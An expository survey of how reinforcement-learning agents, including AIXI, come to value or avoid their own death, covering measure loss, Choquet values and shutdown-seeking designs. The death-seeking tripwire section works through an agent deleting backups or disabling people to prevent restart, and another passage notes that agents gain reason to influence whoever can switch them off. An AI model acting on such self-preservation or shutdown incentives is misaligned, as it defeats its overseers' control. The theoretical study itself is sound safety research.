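Suppose an agent has five actions at every step, one of which kills it, and γ is 0.9. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γV), where V is the value of the state that follows. With four safe actions at every step, the value of being alive is about ln 4/(1 − 0.9), or 13.9, so each safe action gets a weight of about 262,000 and the fatal one a weight of 1. The agent takes the fatal action about once in a million steps, compared with once in five for an agent that acts at random. Losing future choices acts as a penalty for dying, even though no designer set one.

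This protection depends on how the designer measures variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discuss a version that penalises departures from a default policy. If the default gives all available actions equal probability, the reward becomes the entropy minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. The reward at each step is then at most zero, which is also the reward in death, so the agent has no reason to stay alive.

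The main test used four rooms with food in a corner of each. An agent lost one unit of energy per step and could not move once it had none left. The maximum occupancy agent roamed all four rooms when it had plenty of energy and went straight to food when it was low. A food-seeking agent, whose random actions were adjusted so that it survived equally long, spent most of its time near one food source.

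Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared this approach with active inference, in which an agent minimises the sum of two terms: the gap between the states it expects and those it prefers, and its uncertainty about what its observations mean. They placed the agents in a grid of 25 cells with food in two opposite corners. An agent can tell whether a corner has food only by going there, and it dies when its energy reaches zero.

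The modeller has to set a penalty for the active inference agent being dead. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had already given death a preference of one in a million, which implies a penalty of −ln(10⁻⁶) ≈ 13.8 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this adds up to about 1,382 over all future steps. They tried this value and two lower ones.

| Cost of death | Implied preference for death | Behavior |
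|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Unless its policy is close to deterministic, the agent values near-starvation above a full store of energy |
| 100 | 0.37 | The agent survives and, if its policy is random enough, explores |
| About 1,382 | 0.000001 | The agent lives far longer but keeps to a small part of the grid |

When death has a value of zero, the agent is like the robot in the maze. It is penalised for its uncertainty about the food while it lives, and death ends the penalty. The maximum occupancy agent also receives zero after death, but it is like the pole-balancing cart because it earns reward for as long as it survives.

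Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a cost of 100 for their main comparison. On average, the most random active inference agent survived for 539 steps and the least random for 4,883, but the least random agent spent almost all of its steps at one food source. The maximum occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent with the most similar lifespan. These figures depend partly on the choice of 100, which conflicts with the preference the experimenters gave the agent.

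Because the grid is so small, researchers can calculate each agent's policy directly and see exactly how changing one number affects it. But the agent starts with the information that running out of energy is fatal, so the experiment can't show how it would learn this. The Hopper agents learned from experience, but they could fall repeatedly because the program reset them each time. The simulations are good evidence of the direction in which a given value of death shifts an agent's behaviour. They can't show how strongly a more capable machine would protect itself, or whether a penalty of 100 would be sensible in any other environment.

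### Homeostatic agents

Animals keep their temperature, energy and other internal variables within limits. Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards an agent for doing the same. In a common version, the reward for an action is the amount by which it brings an internal variable closer to a set point. If the set point is 15 units of energy and the agent has 5, a meal of 10 units gives a reward of 10. A second meal right after would take the agent past the set point and give a negative reward, so the agent has no reason to eat without limit.

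The value of death still depends on how the designer defines the reward. In this version, without discounting, an agent that starves from 15 units to zero loses 15 in total reward, however long it could otherwise have lived. If the designer instead penalises the agent for its distance from the set point at every step and gives zero reward after death, a hungry agent with no food in reach benefits from dying. If the designer gives it a reward of 1 for every step within the limits, it has the same reason to keep going as the cart.

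Many homeostatic robots cannot die. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a simulated robot with hunger, thirst and curiosity that learns words by interacting with a caregiver. These needs affect its behaviour, but it continues to function even if they go unmet. The paper's own simulated agent has a body that can fail permanently, and it learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. When damage carried over from one encounter to the next, the agent's choice of words affected the rest of its life. When the experimenters reset the body, its words still influenced the partner but no longer affected its survival.

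Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that mortal homeostatic agents could come to care for others, because their future options depend on other agents staying alive and capable. They offer no experiment to support this. The same dependence gives an agent a reason to influence anyone who controls its survival, including a person who can switch it off.

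## Death as missing probability

In the models described so far, the designer adds the ending explicitly, as an absorbing state, a termination signal or a penalty for being dead. AIXI's definition includes none of these, but some of its hypotheses assign probabilities that sum to less than one. Martin and colleagues proposed interpreting the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its own chance of dying. Under this interpretation, AIXI has a model of death and a death reward, though nobody designed it to have either.

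### Where the missing probability comes from

A semimeasure is a function ν that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every finite sequence of symbols x. The number is the probability that the whole sequence starts with x. The empty sequence gets at most 1, and for every x,

ν(x) ≥ the sum of ν(xy) over all possible next symbols y.

If ν assigns exactly 1 to the empty sequence and the two sides are always equal, ν is an ordinary probability measure. If the right-hand side is smaller, some probability is missing after x.

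The missing probability comes from programs that stop printing. For example, suppose one program prints the symbol 1 forever, and another of equal weight prints it twice and then keeps computing without printing anything more. The mixture of the two gives probability 1 to a sequence that starts with 11, but only ½ to one that starts with 111. No other third symbol has any probability, so half of the probability is missing at the third symbol.

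No general method exists for identifying programs like the second one and leaving them out, although doing so is easy in this example. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print its next symbol one step later or never, and telling these cases apart is a form of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures, so a mixture built from a list of programs has to include the defective ones.

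Such a mixture can be approximated from below by running every program for longer and longer and crediting each sequence with the weight of the programs that have printed it so far. The estimate never decreases, and it converges to the right value. A function that some program can approximate in this way is called lower semicomputable, and AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments of this type. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers an alternative mixture that excludes every program whose output eventually stops. This mixture is harder to approximate, since even a procedure that can revise its answers any number of times isn't guaranteed to converge to its values.

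### Measure loss as the chance of death

For an agent that acts, ν gives the probability of the next percept e after a history h and an action a. Martin and colleagues define the measure loss at that point as

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts. The agent dies at a step if the environment returns no percept, and L is the probability that this happens. The definition is very flexible, because for any sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

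Wyeth and Hutter give the example of the "perilous" environment, where the agent chooses between actions 1 and 2 and its reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe, but after action 2 the environment stops with probability ½. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, so always choosing action 1 has a value of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 has to survive t times to receive its reward at step t, which also has probability 2⁻ᵗ. Its value is 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, so the agent does better by always choosing action 1.

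In this model, the agent gets no reward on a step that kills it, because the reward is part of the percept that never arrives. In the gamble worked through earlier, the agent collected its bonus b before dying. If the agent also loses the current step's reward when it dies, the safe action is still worth V_alive but the risky one is worth (1 − p)(V_alive + b), so the agent should accept the gamble only if b is greater than pV_alive/(1 − p). With a one-in-ten chance of death and V_alive at 10, the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 1.11.

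### Why missing probability amounts to a death reward of zero

Martin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that, for an agent that maximises value, measure loss is equivalent to a death state with a reward of zero. They take any environment μ and construct a second one, μ′, with an extra "death percept" whose reward is 0. Ordinary percepts keep their probabilities from μ, and the death percept receives the missing probability L. Once the death percept occurs, it repeats for ever. The probabilities in μ′ therefore sum to one at every step.

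The value of a policy is a sum over all future steps and percept sequences, in which each term is a discounted reward multiplied by the probability of the sequence that leads to it. In μ′, each term is the same as in μ if the agent is still alive at that step, and 0 if it is dead, because the reward is then 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the agent has no reason to behave differently in them.

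Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason about death without representing it explicitly. They also suggest that the agreement between two different formalisms should increase confidence that both capture something general. The agreement is weak evidence for that, because they built μ′ to match μ, and the two would not have matched with any death reward other than 0. The model can still express the effect of a nonzero death reward indirectly, since adding 5 to every live reward affects the agent's choices just as a death reward of −5 would.

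The theorem also depends on the definition of value. Leike and Hutter distinguish two definitions that agree for ordinary probability measures but disagree for semimeasures. The recursive definition, which Martin and colleagues use, counts every reward the agent receives before the environment ends. The older, iterative definition takes the total reward over the first m steps, weights it by the probability that the environment lasts all m steps, and lets m grow without limit. It therefore counts rewards only in futures that never end. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward ε and the environment continues for ever without further rewards. An agent using the recursive definition takes the reward of 1, but one using the iterative definition takes ε, because it ignores a reward that is followed by the environment's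 end.

Theorem 5 fails for the iterative definition, because adding a death state to this example makes the first action's short future endless, so its reward now counts. If the agent faces a constant ten per cent chance of death at every step, whatever it does, its chance of surviving m steps approaches 0 as m grows. All policies then have an iterative value of 0, and the agent has no grounds for preferring one to another. This matters for claims about AIXI in general, since theorists originally used the iterative definition for AIXI with an infinite horizon.

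### An agent that knows its environment

To separate the effect of rewards from the effect of learning, Martin and colleagues first consider the agent AIμ, which knows the true environment μ from the start. If an action has a measure loss of 1, every percept after it has probability 0, so the action's value is 0. AIμ therefore chooses certain death if every other action has a negative value, and avoids it if any other action has a positive value.

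Two theorems follow directly. If rewards are never negative and some action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7). If rewards are always negative, every action the agent might survive has a negative value, so AIμ takes a fatal action as soon as one is available (Theorem 8). The behavior reverses because the live rewards shift while the implicit death reward stays at zero.

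*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had earlier discussed the question less formally. It suggested that a robot with AIXI as its brain would probably kill itself if its upbringing led it to expect maximal reward forever after death, and probably not if it expected minimal reward. Under the missing-probability model, the range of the rewards determines whether the agent seeks death, so no upbringing is needed.

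Both theorems concern certain and immediate death, and neither extends to actions that only risk death. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards in the perilous environment leaves 0.4 for the safe action and 1.4 for the risky one. Always playing safe is then worth 0.4, and always taking the risk is worth 1.4/3, or about 0.47. The agent therefore accepts a 50% chance of death at every step, although every reward it can receive is positive. This doesn't contradict Theorem 7, since no single action is certain to kill the agent.

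Theorem 7 also does not cover death that is delayed by one step. In Leike and Hutter's example, rewards are never negative, yet an agent that maximises expected reward takes a reward of 1 and dies on the next step.

Negative rewards don't make an agent take every risk of death either. Suppose an agent receives −1 per step, γ is 0.9, and it has one chance to take an action that kills it with probability 0.1. Carrying on as before is worth −10. If the risky action has a reward of −R, it is worth 0.9 × (−R − 9). The agent therefore prefers the risky action only when R is below about 2.1.

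### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so it uses the measure loss of its mixture ξ to estimate the chance that it will die at the next step. The estimate starts above zero even in a perfectly safe world, because ξ includes programs that stop. Theorem 9 shows that if the true environment is computable and never loses any probability, the estimate goes to zero with probability one, because the predictions of ξ converge to the true ones, which sum to one. In the example of the two programs, a third 1 rules out the program that stops after two 1s.

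The estimate can move in the same direction in a dangerous environment. Every risky environment μ has a safe counterpart, which Martin and colleagues denote μ_norm. Its percept probabilities are those of μ divided by their sum at each step, so that they add up to one. The two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to percepts if the agent survives, and differ only in whether it might die.

Each time the agent survives, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of its belief in μ to its belief in μ_norm by 1 − L, where L is the measure loss of μ at that step. The ratio therefore never rises (Theorem 10). Only the agent's death could be evidence for μ over μ_norm, and the agent cannot update its beliefs after it dies.

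Suppose the true chance of death is ten per cent at every step, and the agent considers only the true hypothesis and its safe counterpart, with equal initial weights.

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one | Probability of the risky hypothesis | Estimated chance of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 11% | 1.1% |
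| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The second column is 0.9ⁿ after n steps. A strong initial belief in danger delays the process but does not stop it. If the risky hypothesis starts with a thousand times the weight of the safe one, their weights are about equal after 66 steps.

The change in belief affects what the agent does. Suppose the hazardous action was the only one available for the first 20 steps, and a safe action worth 1 per step now appears. The agent can take the hazardous action one last time for a bonus. Given the true risk, it should do so only if the bonus exceeds 1.11, as calculated above, but because it estimates the risk at 1.1 per cent, it does so for any bonus over 0.11.

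### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Martin and colleagues attribute this result to an observation selection effect, meaning that the agent only experiences histories in which it has stayed alive. A better reasoner with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion. If 1,000 agents start in the risky environment and 1,000 in the safe one, about 122 of the first group and all of the second are alive after 20 steps. A survivor that doesn't know which group it belongs to therefore has an 11 per cent chance of being in danger, which matches the figure in the table.

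A philosophical dispute about human extinction depends on the same point. Several authors have argued that humanity is bound to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would kill everyone, because nobody could find such a catastrophe in the historical record. Thomas (2024) rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In Thomas's main example, every generation on Earth faces the same unknown chance of a supervolcanic eruption. Suppose that any eruption would be fatal. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, should conclude that eruptions are very unlikely, just as he would conclude that a coin rarely lands heads after seeing it land tails 1,000 times. Jill lives on Mars and, unlike Jack, could have watched life on Earth end. But both have seen the same history, so Thomas argues that they should draw the same conclusion.

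The argument assumes that people should match their expectations to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. Thomas expects this premise to be controversial. Anyone who accepts it should regard AIXI's growing confidence as a correct response to its evidence. An engineer who started with the same beliefs and watched a single agent survive for 20 steps would reach the same estimate.

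The engineer has an advantage only when agents die. An engineer who sees 878 of 1,000 agents destroyed knows that the environment is dangerous. The destroyed agents learn nothing, and a survivor learns of the danger only if its percepts include the other agents' deaths. An engineer who knows the hazard therefore can't count on an agent to discover it from experience, however well the agent reasons.

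Near misses don't solve this problem for AIXI. In the general version of Thomas's example, Jack knows the probability q that life survives each eruption, so he can count the eruptions in the geological record and work out the risk of a fatal one. AIXI isn't given q, and one of its hypotheses is that eruptions are frequent and never kill anybody. If q is really 0.9, surviving 20 eruptions favours that hypothesis over the truth by about 8 to 1.

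### The agent that never jumps

The safe hypothesis gains ground only when the agent runs a risk. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. As long as it stays put, the true hypothesis has no measure loss on the path that the agent follows. A rival hypothesis in which jumping is harmless makes exactly the same predictions, and the ratio between the two never changes. (The rival has to be specified separately here. After a jump the percept probabilities sum to zero, and nobody can rescale zero to one.)

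The agent becomes certain that it will go on living, given how it behaves, but it never becomes certain that it would survive the jump, because it would have to jump and survive to learn that. So AIXI's estimate of a risk keeps falling if it repeatedly takes the risk and survives, but can stay high if it avoids the risk.

Martin and colleagues assume that AIXI will never jump. Theorem 7 guarantees this for AIμ, which knows that the fall is fatal, but a learning agent may start with different beliefs. Suppose that staying put gives a reward of 0.2 per step, and that AIXI thinks a jump is equally likely to kill it or to bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, jumping is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 0.2, so AIXI jumps. It remains cautious only if its initial beliefs and the available rewards make jumping worth less than staying.

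### How much the limit theorem establishes

By Theorem 11, if the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero along any sequence of actions, with probability one under the true environment. Martin and colleagues write that this happens regardless of the true probability of death.

The proof compares the predictions of ξ with those of the safe counterpart μ_norm. It averages the squared difference between them at each step, weighting histories by their true probabilities under μ, and sums these averages over all steps. No history is more probable under μ than under μ_norm, so weighting by μ_norm instead would give a total at least as large. A standard bound from Solomonoff's theory of prediction limits that larger total to ln 2 × K(μ_norm), where K is again the length in bits of the shortest program. For a 100-bit program, the limit is about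 69. Because the sum is finite, the averages must shrink to zero, so the predictions of ξ approach those of μ_norm, a hypothesis in which no probability is missing.

With a ten per cent chance of death at every step, the histories that reach step t have a combined probability of 0.9ᵗ⁻¹. Weighted by these probabilities, the squared differences would add up to only 10 even if every one of them were 1. The total is therefore finite whether or not AIXI learns anything, so a finite total doesn't show that the agent's estimate converges.

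The phrase "with probability one" has a related problem, because the probabilities of a semimeasure don't add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter give the phrase a definite meaning by proving that every semimeasure that assigns 1 to the empty sequence corresponds to a unique ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories together. The missing probability at any point becomes the probability that the history stops there. Under a constant ten per cent hazard, this distribution gives endless histories a total probability of zero. Theorem 11 is then only vacuously true in this environment, because a statement about what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity applies only to endless histories.

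The theorem has more content if the agent has some chance of surviving for ever. Suppose the chance of death at step t is 1/(t+1)², which gives ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying the chances of survival gives a probability of ½ that the agent lives for ever. If it does, AIXI's estimate of the hazard goes to zero, but so do the true hazard and AIμ's estimate. More generally, if the hazards along a history add up to infinity, the chance of surviving them all is zero, so on almost every history that never ends, the hazards have a finite sum and must shrink to zero. Read this way, Theorem 11 doesn't show that AIXI ends up more mistaken about its safety than an agent that knows the truth.

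Using the probabilities of μ_norm as weights throughout gives a more useful claim. Solomonoff's bound then shows that AIXI's estimate goes to zero with probability one under μ_norm. If the hazard is ten per cent whatever happens, the percepts of the agents that survive any number of steps follow μ_norm exactly. So among the few agents that survive a very large number of steps, nearly all will consider themselves safe, and one in ten of them will die at the next step. The table shows the same result for a small number of steps, without taking a limit. It rests on Theorem 10, which doesn't have these difficulties.

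### A death-seeking agent as a safeguard

Since the level of the rewards determines whether AIμ seeks or avoids death, Martin and colleagues ask whether a designer could control a dangerous agent by setting that level. They tentatively propose making all rewards negative, so that an agent that became competent enough to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further and becoming a threat. They call this a tripwire. Tripwires usually need an explicit condition that the agent must not violate, which a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around. A death-seeking agent would need no such condition and no enforcement, because it would seek the outcome that the designer intends.

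They also concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem. The agents in their theorems are incomputable, and they warn that the agents people build may behave differently.

The theorems give the proposal only limited support. AIμ knows everything about its environment from the first step, so Theorem 8 does not cover an agent that gradually becomes more capable and dies on reaching some threshold. The designer would have to set the threshold by controlling which ways of dying are available to the agent. If an easy one is available from the start, the agent is useless, but if only difficult ones are available, the first one it manages may harm other people. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), who develop the idea into a design in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, mention that an agent with access to a bomb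 could destroy a large part of the population along with itself.

In this model, the agent also benefits from making its end permanent. Suppose it receives −1 per step, γ is 0.9, and its owners would restart it immediately with probability 0.3 if it switched itself off. A restart returns it to a life worth −10, so switching off is worth −3. Destroying itself beyond repair is worth 0. The agent would therefore spend one step making a restart impossible before ending its existence, as long as the reward for that step was above −3. It might delete backups or disable the people who could restart it.

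AIXI never observes its own death, so its belief that a particular action would be fatal has to come from its initial weights and from indirect evidence. Each attempt it survives is evidence against that belief. The table's third row shows an agent that has survived 20 attempts, each with a ten per cent chance of killing it. The agent now puts the chance that its next attempt will be fatal at about one in ninety, so it has correspondingly less reason to try again.

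With rewards between −1 and 0, the safeguard also fails if somebody adds 1 to all of them, perhaps because other software expects rewards between 0 and 1.

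## Missing probability read as ignorance

The proposal to make an agent seek its own death by giving it only negative rewards assumes that missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it can instead be read as the agent's ignorance, since a hypothesis that stops producing predictions may just not specify what happens next. An agent that doesn't know what happens next has no particular reason to value the future at zero.

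Suppose a program correctly computes an agent's percepts for a year and then gets stuck in an infinite loop because of a flaw in its arithmetic. If the program is read as a literal description of the world, it implies that the interaction ends after a year. It can also be read as a forecasting tool that works for a year and is useless afterwards. Nothing connects the point where a program gets stuck to any danger the agent faces. Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that measure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. In a post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth calls the interpretation of measure loss as death insufficiently justified.

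Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, objects to a similar idea, that the missing probability is the chance that the universe will end. Sequence prediction is supposed to be a universal framework because one can encode anything as a sequence of symbols. If so, one can encode the end of the universe too, perhaps as a special symbol that repeats forever. Martin and colleagues' death percept encodes an agent's death in this way. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as "primarily a formal necessity", adopted because they let a class of hypotheses contain its own universal mixture. This counts against the death reading but doesn't give special support to the ignorance reading.

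### Credal sets

A precise Bayesian agent has one probability distribution. Theorists of imprecise probability instead represent an agent's beliefs by a set of distributions, called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* likens the set to a "credal committee", in which each member has a precise opinion and the committee together represents the agent.

Wyeth and Hutter turn a semimeasure ν into a credal set called its core. The core contains every probability distribution p over endless histories that satisfies

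p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

Each member of the core keeps all the probability that ν assigns and distributes the probability missing after a history x among the infinite continuations of x, in any proportions.

In the earlier mixture of two programs, one printing 1s forever and the other stopping after two 1s, half of the probability is missing at the third symbol. Under the ignorance reading, there is always a third symbol, so if the only symbols are 0 and 1, the probability of a 1 can be anything from ½ to 1.

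### The Choquet integral

An agent with a credal set has a range of expected values for each policy, so it needs a rule for comparing ranges. Wyeth and Hutter use an integral that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. If f is the total discounted reward of an endless history and is never negative, its Choquet integral is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db.

For each level b, ν(f ≥ b) is the minimum probability under ν that the total is at least b, and the integral adds up these minimums over all levels. For an ordinary probability distribution, the integral is the usual expected value. For a semimeasure, the probability missing after x counts towards level b only if every continuation of x reaches b. The integral therefore values missing probability at the worst possible continuation, and it equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the core.

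Suppose in the example that a 1 gives a reward of 1, a 0 gives a reward of 0, and the reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Every history that starts with 11 has a total reward of at least ¾, so levels up to ¾ have probability 1. Levels between ¾ and 1 have probability ½, the probability of the program that never stops. The integral is therefore ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ⅞.

The death reading gives the same answer. The agent has an even chance of a total of 1 and an even chance of stopping with ¾, which averages ⅞. The two readings agree because death and the worst continuation, in which every reward is 0, both add nothing to the total. By Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 11, the Choquet integral equals the recursive value that Martin and colleagues use whenever the lowest possible reward is 0. AIXI's rewards usually meet this condition, and when they do, an agent's choices don't show whether it expects death or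 assumes the worst continuation.

### The perilous environment

The readings differ when the lowest possible reward isn't 0. In the perilous environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk of ending the interaction, while action 2 is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or end the interaction. Under the death reading, with rewards weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth ⅔.

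Always choosing action 1 involves no missing probability, so its Choquet value is also 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 still has predictions at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and in that case its reward is 2. The rest of the probability is missing, and the integral assigns it the lowest possible reward, which is 1. The value is

Σ 2⁻ᵗ × [2 × 2⁻ᵗ + 1 × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)] = Σ 2⁻ᵗ + Σ 4⁻ᵗ = 1 + ⅓ = 4/3.

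The ranking has reversed. If rewards are sure to continue and none can be below 1, action 2 can't do worse than action 1, and it sometimes does better.

If the gap means the machine is destroyed, an agent that follows the Choquet value collects only ⅔ on average and soon destroys itself. If the gap is only a flaw in the hypothesis, an agent that follows the death reading gives up at least ⅓ to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. The semimeasure is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use it to tell which mistake it is making.

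The Choquet value also depends on which rewards the modeller lists as possible, including any that the environment never gives. If the list includes 0 as well as 1 and 2, the worst continuation yields no reward, the value of always choosing action 2 falls to ⅔, and the agent goes back to action 1. In general, if the lowest reward on the list is m, always choosing action 2 is worth ⅔ × (1 + m), so the agent prefers action 2 only when m is above ½.

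But shifting the whole scale makes no difference. The table compares the two policies when the modeller subtracts 1 or 3 from both rewards and the list contains no other rewards.

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Death reading: always 1 | Death reading: always 2 | Choquet value: always 1 | Choquet value: always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | ⅔ | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −⅓ | −2 | −5/3 |

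Under the death reading, the preferred action changes between the first and second rows. The Choquet value of action 2 is higher by ⅓ in every row, because the lowest possible reward shifts with the other rewards.

Reading missing probability as ignorance removes the death-seeking behaviour that Martin and colleagues proved for negative rewards. An action that is certain to end all predictions has the same Choquet value as receiving the lowest possible reward for ever. No alternative can be worth less, so the agent never has a positive reason to choose such an action. If a designer makes every reward negative so that the agent will end itself, the agent will instead treat the end of its predictions as the worst possible outcome. It will give up some reward to avoid that outcome whenever it can count on something better than the minimum.

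### What a finished history is worth

Wyeth and Hutter's main aim is to let AIXI pursue goals other than a sum of rewards. They replace the sum with a utility function u, which assigns a number to a whole history. An agent might, for instance, value what it learns and receive no rewards. When a history breaks off, a sum of rewards has an obvious value, the total so far, but a general utility function has no such default. Under the death reading, the designer therefore has to give a utility to every finite history as well as to every endless one. The value of a policy is then the ordinary expected utility over both kinds.

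With the Choquet integral, the designer can't choose the utility of a finished history, which is always that of its worst endless continuation. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the weights are 2⁻ᵗ, and an agent has received 1 three times. Its total is ⅞, and continuing could bring it to anything between ⅞ and 1. A designer who wants a stop at this point to be as good as an average continuation can set its utility to 15/16. No Choquet integral of the discounted rewards matches this, because it always values the stop at ⅞. Wyeth and Hutter therefore concede that their most general expected utilities under the death reading can't be written as Choquet integrals. The excluded designs include all those in which a stop is worth more than the worst continuation.

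The designer's freedom under the death reading is also limited, because Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Otherwise there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent's only reward is 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes action 1. Without discounting, the agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it earns nothing if it waits for ever.

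A poorly chosen utility for shutdown can have the same effect. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at each step t, weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, can stop at any time, and gets an undiscounted bonus of 1 for stopping. Stopping after n steps is worth 2 − 2⁻ⁿ and never stopping is worth 1. The agent always does better by stopping one step later, so no policy is optimal. Discounting the bonus like the other rewards makes the utility continuous again and guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

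### Computability

Nobody can compute AIXI's values exactly, but some definitions of value are easier to approximate than others. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces estimates that converge to it, even if nobody can tell how close an estimate is. Leike and Hutter proved that, for any chosen margin, a version of AIXI that comes within that margin of the best recursive value is limit computable. With the older iterative value, this fails for at least some choices of the universal machine that defines the mixture. Their proof for the recursive value assumes that rewards are never negative, so a running total never falls.

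Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet value has the stronger property of being lower semicomputable (approximable from below) if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and itself lower semicomputable. The worst-case rule makes this possible because, while a program prints nothing, the integral weights the utility of the worst continuation by the program's probability. Whatever the program prints next can't be worse, so the estimate never decreases.

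The death reading loses this property when some rewards are negative. While the program prints nothing, its history seems to have ended, so the estimate includes no further rewards. If the program then prints a percept with a reward of −1, the estimate falls. When no reward is positive, the estimates approach the value from above, and when rewards have both signs, they can move in either direction. The Choquet value avoids the problem if the rewards have a known minimum, because the modeller can add a constant that makes them all non-negative without changing the ranking of policies.

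The practical gain from Wyeth and Hutter's result is small. Leike and Hutter needed only limit computability for their near-optimal agent, so the new result doesn't improve on theirs, though it can help to prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, converges. The conference paper only outlines several of its proofs, and Wyeth advises most readers to wait for a fuller journal version. A value that is easier to approximate is convenient for theorists, but its convenience isn't evidence about whether a gap in the predictions means death.

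### Whether ignorance justifies pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that reading missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent can't steer events it can't predict, which is some reason to expect mediocre results from a gap in its predictions, but little reason to expect the worst possible results.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, with several others. Γ-maximax ranks options by their best expected value over the credal set. Maximality rejects an option only if some alternative is better under every distribution in the set, and E-admissibility keeps any option that is best under at least one distribution.

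In the perilous environment with possible rewards of 1 and 2, always choosing action 2 is worth between 4/3 and 2, depending on the distribution, and always choosing action 1 is worth exactly 1. All four rules pick action 2, so the reversal doesn't depend on pessimism. If 0 is also a possible reward, action 2 is worth between ⅔ and 2. Γ-maximin then picks action 1, Γ-maximax picks action 2, and the other two rules allow either action. Under the ignorance reading, the familiar cautious behaviour of AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore follows only if we also assume that the agent should prepare for the worst.

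Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a justified way to normalise the semimeasure instead. The best-known candidate is Solomonoff's method, the rescaling that turns a risky environment into its safe counterpart μ_norm. After this rescaling, action 2 in the perilous environment always gives a reward of 2, so the policy of always choosing it has a value of 2. If some of the missing probability represents death, a normalised agent ignores that risk from the first step.

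Normalisation does have an advantage for prediction. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) studies sequences that are only partly predictable, such as one in which every second bit repeats the bit before it and the other bits are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that normalised predictions of the repeated bits converge to the truth. They also found sequences of this kind on which, without normalisation, a fixed share of the probability goes missing again and again at the repeated bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think this happens for some universal semimeasures but not all.

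These sequences never end, so an observer who read the missing probability as a chance of ending would keep raising the same false alarm. Here the missing probability clearly reflects the predictor's limitations. This result doesn't contradict Martin and colleagues' proof that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death approaches zero in a safe, computable environment. That proof covers typical histories of such an environment, whereas the arbitrary bits in these sequences can follow a pattern that no program computes.

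Normalisation also weakens the computability of Solomonoff's mixture, from lower semicomputable to limit computable. Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts this weaker computability would not simply use a mixture of all limit-computable probability measures, which would have no missing probability to interpret.

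## Agents whose code the environment can overwrite

In the models described so far, one policy chooses every action until the interaction with the environment ends. If something rewrites the agent's code, the interaction continues under a different policy. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau treat this event as the agent's death, and call an agent mortal if its code can change so that it stops maximising its original utility function.

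A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), lets the agent rewrite itself but gives the environment read-only access to the code. Orseau and Ring tested their agents with an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent can get more reward than any other course would bring if it turns itself into a program that always takes one default action. If ordinary life brings a reward of 0.5 per step, a genuine offer 1 per step from then on, and a false one 0, an agent that maximises reward should accept if it thinks the offer is more likely genuine than not, because it values its own code only for the reward the code brings.

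### The delusion box

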